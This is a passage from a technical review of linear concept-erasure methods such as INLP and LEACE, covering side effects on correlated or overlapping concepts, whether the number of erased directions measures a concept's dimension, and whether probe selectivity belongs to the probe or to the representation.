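In the first dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". In the second, the task was to decide whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept was the author's gender. In the third, the task was to classify a tweet's sentiment, and the concept was the author's race. In the fourth, which was artificial, the task was to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length.

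For each dataset, they trained a clean task classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifier could not learn to use the concept. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP to its input. Since the classifier didn't use the concept, selective erasure should have left its accuracy unchanged.

On the artificial data, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50 per cent) at every level of correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was higher. The contradiction classifier's accuracy also fell to chance whenever the labels were correlated at all. On the two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60 per cent.

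Stopping INLP early avoids the collapse but does not prevent the mixing. In the artificial dataset, where INLP was meant to remove sentence length, the researchers could change a sentence's length and measure the effect on the classifier's prediction. When the labels agreed 80 per cent of the time, task accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round. By then, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP, so the edit had made the classifier depend more on length.

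These results weaken the case for amnesic probing, because erasing the concept lowered performance even though the classifier did not use it. Comparing the drop with the effect of deleting random directions would not reveal that the concept was unused, because random directions do not target the correlated feature.

Adversarial training had a related problem, because the adversary's accuracy could not show whether the concept had been removed. On the contradiction data, that accuracy levelled off near the rate at which the two labels agreed. Successful removal would give the same result, since the task's own features still predict the concept that often. But Kumar and colleagues prove that a representation that still contains the concept can give the adversary the same accuracy and the task classifier a wider margin.

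A proposed spuriousness score measures reliance on the concept in real text. It compares the classifier's accuracy with that of a clean classifier on examples where the usual correlation fails, such as male nurses. If the two accuracies are 60 and 80 per cent, the score is |1 − 60/80| = 0.25. By this measure, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation without eliminating it, and brought no significant reduction on the other datasets.

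### How far the argument extends

There is some evidence that erasure often works in practice, even though such constructions exist. Gender and profession are correlated in the biographies that Belrose and colleagues used, yet LEACE reduced accuracy on professions by only two points. Total collapse is also specific to methods that keep deleting directions, and LEACE is not one of them.

The reply is weaker against mixing, because a single projection can cause it. Kumar and colleagues showed mixing in fine-tuned models as well as in a proof, and they conjecture that any method built on a probing classifier will fail in similar ways. Their experiments predate LEACE, which does not train a probe. In the table, nurses and surgeons stay on opposite sides of zero after LEACE, so a frozen profession classifier would still classify everyone correctly. However, male and female nurses had the same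 profession value before the edit, and now male nurses score 1.6 and female nurses 0.4.

Any method that achieves linear guardedness must do some of this damage. In the example, 80 per cent of women are nurses but only 20 per cent of men are, so the profession coordinate averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. Guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so a guarded edit has to alter that coordinate. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that an erasure does not make a clean classifier depend on the concept, and the guarded edit will fail this check.

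Guardedness and the sanity check correspond to different goals. Preventing a new classifier from guessing gender requires removing the part of profession that predicts it. A test of whether a model uses gender should leave profession intact, even though the two are correlated. For such a test, Kumar and colleagues suggest training on pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. How well this works depends on whether the pairs cover all the ways the concept appears in text.

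### Directions that are not at right angles

Balancing the data does not stop concept directions from overlapping. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) bounds what any linear edit can achieve when they do. Let u and v be unit vectors for concepts A and B, and let r be the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose we want to remove B and keep A.

Orthogonal projection subtracts from u its component along v, which has length |r|. By Pythagoras, 1 − r² of u's squared length remains.

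If u and v do not lie on the same line, an oblique projection P can send v to zero and leave u unchanged. But P must stretch some inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − r²). This is because u = rv + √(1 − r²) s, where s has length 1 and is at right angles to v. Since P deletes v and preserves u, it must send s to u/√(1 − r²), which has length 1/√(1 − r²).

| Cosine r | Share of A's squared length left by orthogonal removal | Minimum stretch for exact separation |
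|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0 | Impossible |

Suppose r = 0.95 and an input contains A at strength 1 and B at strength −1. The two contributions nearly cancel, so u − v has length only 0.32. The edit leaves u, which has length 1. If the representation also contains noise along u − v, the edit stretches it by the same factor.

A compromise still does damage. Samanta and colleagues prove that an edit that deletes v completely and stretches no input by more than a factor of K must move u by at least 1 − K√(1 − r²). For r = 0.95, this minimum is 0.69 with no stretching (K = 1) and 0.38 with K = 2.

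The researchers tested the extreme case in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Sixteen independent features had to share four dimensions, and the researchers fixed A and B in exactly opposite directions (r = −1). Across 30 such networks, LEACE lowered the AUROC for detecting B from the network's output from 0.853 to 0.502, which is chance, but also raised the squared error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.044. Projecting out B's direction had almost the same effect. Since A and B were independent, the damage to A came from the geometry, not from correlated labels.

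Training only the output layer to suppress the output for B left the error for A unchanged. Restoring a single number in that layer, B's bias, brought the AUROC back to 0.820, so the information about B was still there. When two concepts point in opposite directions, no linear edit of the shared representation can delete one without affecting the other, even though suppressing the output for one alone is possible.

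### Overlap weighted by the data's covariance

The cosine depends on the units of the coordinates and does not account for how much the data vary in each direction. For LEACE, a different measure of overlap determines the side effects. The following is derived from the formula of Belrose and colleagues, not from an experiment.

Let Z be the concept to erase and V another concept. We assume that the representations X have an invertible covariance matrix Σ_XX. Σ_XZ and Σ_XV are the cross-covariances of X with Z and V, and Σ_ZX is the transpose of Σ_XZ. LEACE multiplies the centred representation by P = I − W⁺QW, which changes V's cross-covariance with the representation from Σ_XV to PΣ_XV.

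1. The cross-covariance stays the same exactly when W⁺QWΣ_XV = 0.
2. W⁺ is invertible, so this is equivalent to QWΣ_XV = 0.
3. Q projects orthogonally onto the columns of WΣ_XZ. It sends a vector to zero exactly when the vector is at right angles to all those columns, so the condition becomes (WΣ_XZ)ᵀ(WΣ_XV) = 0.
4. W is the symmetric inverse square root of Σ_XX, so WᵀW = Σ_XX⁻¹. Therefore LEACE leaves V's cross-covariance untouched exactly when

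Σ_ZX Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_XV = 0.

Unlike the ordinary cosine, this quantity stays the same under every invertible linear change of coordinates. If X becomes AX, then Σ_ZX becomes Σ_ZX Aᵀ, the inverse covariance becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ_XX⁻¹A⁻¹, and Σ_XV becomes AΣ_XV. When we multiply the three together, every A cancels.

For concepts with two values, the overlap is the covariance between the scores of the best least-squares probes for Z and V. The probe for Z has weights Σ_XX⁻¹Σ_XZ and the probe for V has weights Σ_XX⁻¹Σ_XV, so the covariance between their scores is Σ_ZX Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_XV. LEACE therefore does not change V's cross-covariance with X when the two probes' scores are uncorrelated.

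Let q be the correlation between the two probes' scores. In whitened coordinates, q is the cosine of the angle between the probes' weight vectors, and the squared length of V's weight vector is the share of V's variance that its probe explains. Erasing Z orthogonally projects out the direction of Z's weight vector, so a refitted least-squares probe for V explains 1 − q² times as much of V's variance as before. This is the 1 − r² rule, except that the angle now depends on the data's covariance.

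The quantity q combines the two causes of side effects. If linear probes can predict both labels perfectly, their scores equal the labels, so q is the correlation between the labels. The angle between the concepts' directions then makes no difference to a refitted probe. In the example with nurses and surgeons, that correlation is 0.6, so the refitted probe explains 64 per cent of the variance that the original probe explained.

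With imperfect probes, the angle matters too. Suppose Z and V are independent and each equals 1 or −1 equally often. The representation is Zu + Vv plus noise, where u and v have cosine r and the noise has variance σ² in every direction. Then q = σ²r/(1 + σ² − r²). The table gives the share of V's explained variance that a refitted probe keeps after LEACE erases Z.

| Noise variance σ² | r = 0.6 | r = 0.95 |
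|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 77% |
| 1 | 87% | 25% |
| Very large | 64% | 10% |

Without noise, LEACE separates the two concepts exactly, however small the angle between them. As noise grows, its results approach those of orthogonal removal. A large cosine between two concepts is therefore a sign that erasing one may damage the other, but it does not determine how much.

When the overlap isn't zero, SPLINCE can still keep V's cross-covariance fixed, but the edit is larger. Holstege and colleagues list several other methods with the same aim, all of which delete a subspace other than the usual one.

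### Measuring overlap with the model's own predictions

A test of erasure on correlated data can favour the wrong edit. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary language model that produces only "goes" (70 per cent of the time) and "walk" (30 per cent). One coordinate of its representation encodes whether the verb is singular or plural, and the other encodes which verb it is. Deleting the first coordinate is the right way to erase number, but knowing the verb still reveals the number, so all 0.88 bits of the original information about number remain. Removing that information completely would require deleting the verb as well.

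They solve this by breaking the correlation before measuring. They split each representation into a part inside the supposed concept subspace and a part at right angles to it, then combine the first part from one context with the second part from another, independently chosen context. In these artificial combinations, the verb no longer predicts the number, and deleting the right coordinate gets a perfect score.

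They also avoid probes, by calculating information from the probabilities that the language model itself gives to the next word. An ideal concept subspace meets four criteria:

- **Erasure:** the part outside the subspace carries no information about the concept.
- **Encapsulation:** the part inside carries all the information about it.
- **Containment:** once the concept is known, the part inside carries no further information about the next word.
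- **Stability:** the part outside keeps all the other information about the next word.

The last two correspond to erasure selectivity. Guerner and colleagues measure it on the model's whole prediction, whereas the score based on validation probes covers one chosen concept at a time.

The experiments used LEACE to find a one-dimensional subspace for each concept in GPT-2 and Llama 2. The concepts were the grammatical number of English verbs, the grammatical gender of French adjectives, and the sentiment of restaurant reviews about food, service, noise and ambience. In the table, the ideal value is 1.

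| | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, GPT-2 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Adjective gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Average over all concepts and models | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

LEACE removed about three quarters of the information about verb number and barely damaged the rest of the prediction. This result is the best support for the claim that erasure often works despite correlations in the data. The averages support it less, because erasing opinions about restaurants did more harm. The containment scores also indicate that even a single dimension carries information beyond its concept, which Guerner and colleagues attribute to correlated features.

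For the restaurant concepts, the erasure score was usually much lower on natural representations than on the artificial combinations. Much of what seemed to remain of the concept was therefore information in correlated features. The experiments did not establish why erasure was still incomplete after this correction. Correlations may have distorted LEACE's fit, or the models may encode part of the concept nonlinearly.

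The scores are approximate. The stability score of 1.05 exceeds the intended maximum, which can happen because its numerator is computed from the artificial combinations and its denominator from natural representations. Optimising the four criteria directly takes too much computation, so nobody knows whether a better subspace exists for these concepts.

Guerner and colleagues also replaced the part of the representation inside the subspace with the corresponding part from contexts with a chosen grammatical number. Both English models then ranked the verb form with that number higher almost as often as they had originally ranked the correct form higher. The replacement failed for French gender, where erasure had also scored worst among the grammatical concepts. One dimension can therefore be enough to control a concept even when it holds only about half of the information about it.

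### Erasing one kind of truth

Closely related concepts are a harder test of selective erasure. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B represents five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others, which might suggest a single direction for truth, but they worked poorly on sycophantic answers, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

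The ordinary cosine was a poor guide to which probes would transfer. It was close to zero for most pairs, including definitions and facts about the world, even though a probe trained on definitions scored an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. Ying and colleagues then weighted the cosine by the covariance of the test data, which gives the same formula as q, applied to logistic probes. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer performance, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine did worse because the representations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100 of them. Differences between two probes in the other dimensions lower the ordinary cosine without affecting the probes' scores.

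Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one type of truth, then trained new probes on every type. Accuracy on the erased type fell to chance, but the new probes for the other types were still nearly perfect on their own type, so by that measure the erasure was highly selective.

Some of the new probes, however, still transferred to certain other remaining types but failed completely on the rest. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased type and the type used for training. Erasing one type of truth therefore unevenly damaged what the others had in common, even though each was still readable on its own.

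Ying and colleagues' explanation for this is that a type of truth may have several directions, some shared by many types and others by only a few. Erasing one type also removes the directions it shares with other types, and a new probe then relies on the directions that remain. When they fitted a simple model of shared subspaces to the results, it assigned the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six types, rather than to one universal direction or to directions specific to a single type.

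These results do not follow directly from the derivation of LEACE, which assumes that every input has a label for both concepts. In this experiment, each statement belongs to only one type of truth. The usual test of side effects, which retrains and tests a probe on each type separately, would have missed the loss of transfer.

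## Whether the number of erased directions measures a concept's dimension

Ying and colleagues suggest that a type of truth can have several directions, but the number of directions INLP deletes may not be a reliable count of them. INLP deletes one direction per round for a two-valued concept, so if new probes keep succeeding for forty rounds, the concept appears to fill about forty dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues reasoned this way in 2020 when they wrote that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions. However, R-LACE later hid gender from linear classifiers by deleting one direction from the same word vectors.

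In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) treat the same kind of count as evidence that networks that process video, including Meta's V-JEPA 2, spread physical quantities over many dimensions instead of storing them compactly as a physics simulator would. In one test, they trained a linear probe to predict the sine and cosine of the direction in which a ball was rolling. They projected out the probe's weights, trained a new probe, and repeated this until performance was close to chance. This took roughly 40 to 50 probes for direction of motion and about 20 for telling physically possible videos from impossible ones.

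Jin and colleagues argue that the number of erased directions does not by itself establish a concept's dimension, because changing the coordinates can change that number even if the representation carries the same information.

### What "dimension" could mean

Jin and colleagues separate several quantities that a researcher might have in mind:

- **Generating dimension:** the number of underlying variables that determine the label.
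- **Sufficient linear dimension:** the smallest number of linear scores that hold everything the representation carries about the concept. Given these scores, the rest of the representation does not help to predict it.
- **Cross-covariance rank:** the number of independent directions in which the representation covaries with the labels. For a two-valued concept it is at most 1.
- **Guarding rank:** the smallest number of dimensions that a linear edit must remove to meet a chosen standard of guardedness.
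- **Stopping count:** the number of rounds that INLP completes before its stopping rule ends the process.

Suppose the points form a round, bell-shaped cloud centred on the origin, with the concept present in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants. The label depends on both coordinates, and no single linear score can replace them, so the generating dimension and the sufficient linear dimension are both 2. The cross-covariance rank is 0 because the two classes have the same mean. The guarding rank is 0 if the standard is linear guardedness with a convex loss, because the data already meet it. If the standard is full independence, the guarding rank is 1, because erasing the horizontal coordinate leaves only the vertical one, which carries no information about the concept on its own. INLP with a least-squares probe would remove no directions.

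### One concept, two counts

To show that the stopping count can change while the other quantities stay fixed, Jin and colleagues use two independent, normally distributed variables, S and N, each with variance 1. The label is the sign of S, so N is irrelevant to it. The representation is

X = (S + aN, N).

The number a controls a shear, which slides each point sideways in proportion to its second coordinate. The shear loses no information, because subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first recovers S.

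With a = 0, the representation is (S, N). The best linear probe uses the first coordinate, and deleting that coordinate leaves only N, so INLP stops after one round.

With a = 1, the representation is (S + N, N), and the process goes differently:

1. The best probe has weights (1, −1), since (S + N) − N = S.
2. INLP moves every point at right angles onto the line through the origin and (1, 1). A point's position on this line depends on the sum of its coordinates, S + 2N.
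3. This sum has a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with S. A new linear classifier is therefore right 65 per cent of the time.
4. A second round deletes the only direction left and sends every point to the origin.

The generating dimension, sufficient linear dimension, cross-covariance rank and guarding rank are all 1 in both cases. One deletion would also have been enough for the sheared data if INLP had deleted the horizontal coordinate.

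Undoing the shear after the first round shows that the point (S, N) has become (0, N + S/2). INLP removed S from the first coordinate but added half of it to the second, because its projection is orthogonal in the sheared space but not in the original one.

| Shear a | First direction | Correlation of the remainder with S | Second classifier | Exact count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 50% | 1 |
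| 0.1 | (1, −0.1) | 0.10 | 53% | 2 |
| 0.5 | (1, −0.5) | 0.37 | 62% | 2 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0.45 | 65% | 2 |
| 2 | (1, −2) | 0.37 | 62% | 2 |

Jin and colleagues prove that INLP erases two directions for every non-zero a if it continues until no signal remains, whether or not the probe has a penalty on its weights. With a small shear, however, the signal left after the first round is so weak that a practical stopping rule might end the process there.

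The count can be much further off in larger spaces. In another test, Jin and colleagues used a two-dimensional target in an eight-dimensional representation, with a version of INLP that removed one direction per round. It stopped after two rounds when they only rotated the coordinates, but took eight with each of 200 random maps that stretched some directions at least three times as much as others. Eight is the dimension of the whole space, so that count gives no information about the target.

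### Transforming the right angles too

The count changes because INLP applies ordinary right angles to whatever coordinates it receives. A metric is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, expressed here by a matrix G. For a probe with weights w, the edit under this metric is

h − (w·h / w·Gw) Gw.

This edit is an oblique projection that moves each point along the direction Gw. If G is the identity matrix, that direction is w and the edit is INLP's usual step.

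Jin and colleagues prove that the whole sequence of edits carries over to new coordinates if the metric, the probe and its regulariser (the penalty on its weights) change together. Suppose an invertible matrix A turns each representation h into Ah. One round then works as follows:

1. The weights become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, which keeps every score the same.
2. The metric becomes AGAᵀ. The new arrow is AGAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹w = AGw, which is the old arrow in the new coordinates.
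3. The numbers w·h and w·Gw keep their values, so the edited point is A times the old edited point.

The next round starts from matching data, so the same argument applies. All the scores match, so any stopping rule based on them gives the same count.

To keep the probe the same when representations x are re-expressed as Ax, a penalty on the squared length of its weight vector w must become a penalty on the squared length of Aᵀw′, where w′ is the new weight vector. Someone who uses the same default penalty in both coordinate systems is therefore fitting two different probes. Unpenalised least squares has a similar problem after the first round of erasure, because the data no longer span the space. Many weight vectors then fit equally well, and software usually picks the shortest, which depends on the coordinates.

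The data's covariance matrix Σ is a metric that changes in the required way automatically, since the covariance of Ah is AΣAᵀ. In the example with a = 1, the arrow Σw is (1, 0), and the first edit sends (S + N, N) to (N, N). This removes S completely, so the process stops after one round, as it does without the shear. The match is exact only with the plain covariance matrix, and is lost under common ways of stabilising an estimate of that matrix, such as shrinking it towards the identity matrix.

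The theorem guarantees that the count is the same in both coordinate systems, but that count can be wrong. For example, if a researcher defines right angles in the ordinary way in the sheared coordinates and converts that metric to the unsheared ones, both systems will give the wrong count, 2. The theorem also does not show that covariance is the correct metric for meaning.

### Finite data and practical stopping rules

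Jin and colleagues also repeated the video study's procedure on artificial data. They replaced S with the sine and cosine of a random angle, and N was two-dimensional noise, so the representation had four coordinates. INLP stopped when the probe explained less than 10 per cent of the variance on held-out data or its average error exceeded 80 degrees.

With 4,000 examples and no shear, all 20 runs stopped after one round. With a shear of a = 1, all 20 took more than one round, averaging 5.75, and two had not stopped by the limit of eight. A shear of 0.25 did not change the number of rounds, but every shear from 0.5 to 2 did.

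Each of these probes has two weight vectors, so Joseph and colleagues double the number of rounds to get the dimension. Here that would give an average of 11.5 dimensions in a space with only four, so the weights from different rounds must overlap. The proof that INLP's weights are orthogonal does not apply here because both studies trained their probes with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, instead of plain gradient descent.

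A small sample can inflate the count even without a shear. With 500 examples and a = 0, nine of the 20 runs went on to a second round. The video study measured direction on 392 videos, and the version of V-JEPA 2 it examined most closely has 1,024-dimensional representations. Its figures for layer 8 of that model vary widely. One appendix lists 136 dimensions, which corresponds to 68 probes, while a steering experiment fitted to 240 videos reached the stopping threshold after 25 probes. The appendix lists exactly 400 dimensions for each of the last four layers, which suggests that the procedure hit a limit.

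Information that remains after one direction is deleted is also weak evidence that a concept has more directions. Jin and colleagues generated 1,024-dimensional data in which a single coordinate determined the label, then applied mean projection. When they estimated the class means from 100 examples, a new probe still had an AUROC of 0.881. With 8,000 examples, the AUROC fell to 0.572. Deleting the true coordinate lowered it to 0.499, about chance, so all of the remaining signal had come from errors in estimating one direction.

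### The same images in different coordinates

Jin and colleagues then tested V-JEPA 2's representations of photographs, where the concept was whether a hand was touching an object. They mixed the coordinates with an invertible matrix, rescaled each new coordinate to variance 1, and erased ten directions. They then undid the rescaling and mixing and trained a linear probe in the original coordinates. The table gives averages over five matrices. The stretch is the ratio of the largest factor by which the matrix expands any direction to the smallest.

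| Stretch | AUROC after ten deletions |
|---|---|
| 1 (no mixing) | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.666 |
| 5 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 0.791 |
| 100 | 0.853 |

Standardising each coordinate, a routine precaution, therefore did not remove the dependence. Twenty pure rotations, which preserve right angles, did not change the results. With a metric based on the covariance matrix, the AUROC after ten deletions was 0.518 under every rescaling tested.

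A stricter version used separate images to fit the erasure, train a new probe and test it. It also tuned the probe for each matrix. Before erasure, the AUROC was 0.822. After ten deletions, it was 0.665 in the original coordinates but averaged 0.776 with a stretch of 10. More of the concept remained in the mixed coordinates in all 25 comparisons.

These tests compare what remains after a fixed number of rounds. Jin and colleagues did not rely on stopping counts because the validation set of 200 images was too small for their stopping rule. They also chose the matrices to stress the method. The experiment is good evidence that coordinates can affect INLP on real representations, but it does not estimate how much the count would vary between normally trained networks.

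### Why LEACE commutes with a change of coordinates

LEACE avoids this dependence on coordinates without any adjustment. This follows from a theorem by Belrose and colleagues, who prove that its edit is the smallest under every measure of squared length of the form xᵀMx, where M is positive definite.

Let P be the LEACE matrix for centred representations X that vary in every direction, which makes the smallest edit unique. Let P′ be the LEACE matrix for AX, where A is an invertible matrix.

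1. Every edit K of AX has a counterpart for X, namely A⁻¹KA, which changes the coordinates, applies K and changes them back.
2. K erases the concept exactly when its counterpart does. The cross-covariance Σ_XZ becomes AΣ_XZ, and KAΣ_XZ is zero exactly when A⁻¹KAΣ_XZ is zero.
3. The ordinary size of the edit K equals the size of its counterpart measured with M = AᵀA.
4. The smallest edit of AX is therefore the counterpart of the smallest edit of X under this M. But P is the smallest for every M, so A⁻¹P′A = P.

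Multiplying out gives P′AX = APX. Changing coordinates and then erasing has the same result as erasing and then changing coordinates.

The argument does not work for INLP or mean projection when they use ordinary right angles, because the counterpart of an orthogonal projection is generally oblique. The table shows the result of applying each edit once to the example and then undoing any shear.

| Edit | Without a shear | With a = 1, after undoing the shear |
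|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (0, N) | (0, N + S/2) |
| Mean projection | (0, N) | (−N, N) |
| LEACE | (0, N) | (0, N) |

Mean projection still erases the concept in one step, but the coordinates affect where the points land. Although finding the difference between two means requires no angles or lengths, as Yao and colleagues note, projecting it out at right angles does.

The number of dimensions that LEACE removes is stable, but it does not measure the concept's dimension either. It equals the cross-covariance rank, which is always less than the number of classes. The 17 dimensions that LEACE removed from BERT for part of speech therefore reflect the number of tags more than how BERT represents grammar.

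### Whether a network's own coordinates are special

A defender of the count could reply that training determines a network's coordinates and nobody shears them afterward, so the count in those coordinates may describe something real. Jin and colleagues accept that ordinary geometry is legitimate to study, provided that researchers declare it as part of what they are measuring.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) raises an objection. Multiplying a representation by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, leaves the network's function unchanged. When Cain did this to two small image classifiers, their predictions stayed the same, but on average one or two of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed. If the number of erased directions differs between two such versions of a network, it cannot explain anything about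 the network's behaviour, which is the same in both.

Cain's proof assumes that the next layer starts with a linear map. Many networks instead apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, or divide the representation by its length. A shear would change the result of either operation. The network's computation at those points therefore depends on particular coordinates or on ordinary length, which is the best argument for treating a network's own coordinates as meaningful.

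Knowing which coordinates matter would settle which count to report, but that count could still exceed the guarding rank, so it would not necessarily measure the concept's dimension. For example, if the network's own coordinates are the sheared ones with a = 1, INLP takes two rounds to erase a concept that deleting a single direction could remove.

Some researchers derive a metric from a stated principle instead of assuming the ordinary one. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes a "causal inner product" proposed by Park and colleagues for the vectors a language model uses to choose its next word. This inner product puts concepts that can vary independently at right angles. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a metric that puts all of a representation's basic directions at right angles.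 Either choice is easier to defend than an unexamined default. But a researcher who uses either one has assumed the right angles and cannot present them as a discovery. Different principles may also lead to different counts of directions.

Joseph and colleagues have other evidence for their view besides the count. Many individual neurons in V-JEPA 2 respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and their preferences cover the full circle. Such a code is spread over many neurons, but it need not occupy many dimensions. If a neuron prefers the angle φ, the simplest model of its response to motion at angle θ is

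cos(θ − φ) = cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ.

The responses of neurons that follow this formula depend only on cos θ and sin θ, so the population's responses trace an ellipse in a plane, no matter how many neurons there are.

Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. They used probes fitted to 240 videos to push the representations of 103 other videos towards a direction of 90 degrees, then measured the direction with a separate probe trained only on those 103 videos. The measured direction's average distance from the target fell from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees with 20 probes, but stayed above 50 degrees with one to five. Jin and colleagues agree that this is evidence about the subspace in the network's own coordinates.

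The small sample may partly explain why so many probes were needed. With 240 videos and 1,024 dimensions, many different weight vectors fit the training data equally well, so moving a representation along one probe's weight vector may barely change another probe's prediction. Steering along the differences between the average representations for each direction of motion would help to test this, especially if the researchers measured the effect on the network's own output. If this steering failed but steering along a larger set of directions succeeded, the case for a high-dimensional representation would be much stronger.

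Another test is to retrain the network. Jin and colleagues cite a proof by Roeder and colleagues that, under certain conditions, the data determine the representations of a broad class of models only up to an invertible linear map. Two training runs could therefore produce networks that behave alike but have differently stretched coordinates. If the count stayed the same across many runs, with the metric, probe, penalty and stopping rule all fixed in advance, it would be more plausible that training produces coordinates in which the count is meaningful.

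## Whether selectivity belongs to the probe or to the representation

The number of directions that INLP erases depends on the network, the coordinates and the stopping rule. Similarly, when a probe gets 97 per cent of real part-of-speech tags right and 71 per cent of random ones, the 26-point difference, called selectivity, could be a property of the probe, the layer it reads or the two together.

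Researchers interpret probe selectivity in different ways. Hewitt and Liang mainly used it to choose between probes. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Belinkov writes selectivity as a function of the probe, the network, the data used to train each, and the control data.

### The case for the probe

The control task gives each word a random label, such as adverb for "run" and conjunction for "table", and the network never sees these labels. The probe can learn them only from its own training, so control accuracy seems to measure how much the probe can memorise.

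On ELMo's first contextual layer, selectivity was 26.0 for a linear probe and 4.5 for an MLP. Both probes used the same representation, so selectivity cannot be a property of the representation alone.

### The same probe on different layers

The case that selectivity belongs to the representation comes from keeping the probe's design fixed and changing its input. Hewitt and Liang did this with both of ELMo's contextual layers and with an untrained network that kept ELMo's word vectors but had random weights in the layers that combine words with their context. Each cell shows the probe's accuracy on part-of-speech tagging minus its accuracy on the control task.

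| Representation | Linear probe | MLP with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 − 75.7 = 20.6 | 97.1 − 95.5 = 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 − 65.2 = 31.4 | 97.0 − 88.2 = 8.8 |

Switching from the MLP to the linear probe raises selectivity by 19 to 23 points, depending on the representation. Switching from the untrained network to layer 2 raises it by 11 points with the linear probe and 7 with the MLP. Selectivity in this table therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, but more on the probe.

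Whether the probe or the representation affects selectivity more depends on which probes and tasks one compares. An MLP with two hidden layers had a probe selectivity of 4.2 on layer 1, so comparing the two MLPs would have made the choice of probe look unimportant. For dependency edges, the representation had the larger effect. With a bilinear probe, probe selectivity was −4.3 on the untrained network, 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. With an MLP, it was −9.0, −1.0 and 1.4. Changing the representation shifted it by up to 10 or 11 points, and changing the probe shifted it by 5 to 8.

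Hewitt and Liang used these results to question a common finding that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second. The linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2. They suggest that probes on layer 1 can more easily identify the word and use it to help predict the tag, since that layer is closer to the original word vectors.

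Almost all of the change in probe selectivity comes from the control task. Between the untrained network and layer 2, the linear probe's real accuracy rises by 0.3 points and its control accuracy falls by 10.5. Memorising words is therefore a less plausible explanation for the 96.6 per cent on layer 2 than for the 96.3 per cent on the untrained network. But this does not establish that layer 2 represents parts of speech better than layer 1, because a layer could gain probe selectivity just by making words harder to identify.

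The ranking of the layers is also less consistent than Hewitt and Liang suggest. They describe probes on layer 2 as more selective for both tasks and with every probe, but the bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. The half-point gap may be noise, since the MLP probe's selectivity on layer 1 is −1.0 in this comparison and −0.7 in their main one.

### What a probe needs in order to memorise

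A probe can apply the tag it has memorised for "run" only if it can identify the word from the representation. The argument that only the probe can learn random labels overlooks this dependence.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on the smallest GPT-2. They compared a logistic probe, an MLP and a prompting method that has no separate classifier. For prompting, they kept GPT-2 frozen and trained 200 vectors, placed before the text, to make the network output the tag itself. They then repeated the experiment with all of GPT-2's weights reset to random values. Each cell again shows real accuracy minus control accuracy.

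| Method | Pretrained GPT-2 | GPT-2 with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 − 74.48 = 19.80 | 13.14 − 7.66 = 5.48 |
| MLP | 94.01 − 69.58 = 24.43 | 47.89 − 45.71 = 2.18 |
| Logistic probe | 89.56 − 48.75 = 40.81 | 38.84 − 35.76 = 3.08 |
| Always guessing the most common tag | 12.58 − 6.58 = 6.00 | 12.58 − 6.58 = 6.00 |

Control accuracy fell by 13 to 67 points with all three methods. If it measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, it should have stayed the same. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

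The methods also rank differently on the two networks, with prompting lowest in probe selectivity on the pretrained network and highest on the random one. The ranking on the random network means little, however, because always guessing the most common tag gives higher selectivity than all three methods. Guessing has positive selectivity only because the most common real tag is more frequent than the most common control tag.

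The 16-point gap between the MLP and the logistic probe on the pretrained network is not purely an effect of the probe either, because the logistic probe read only GPT-2's last layer, whereas the MLP read a weighted average of all layers.

Random weights lowered control accuracy in GPT-2, but in Hewitt and Liang's experiment the untrained network had the highest control accuracy of the three representations. A likely reason is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset all the weights. The term "untrained network" can therefore refer to different baselines.

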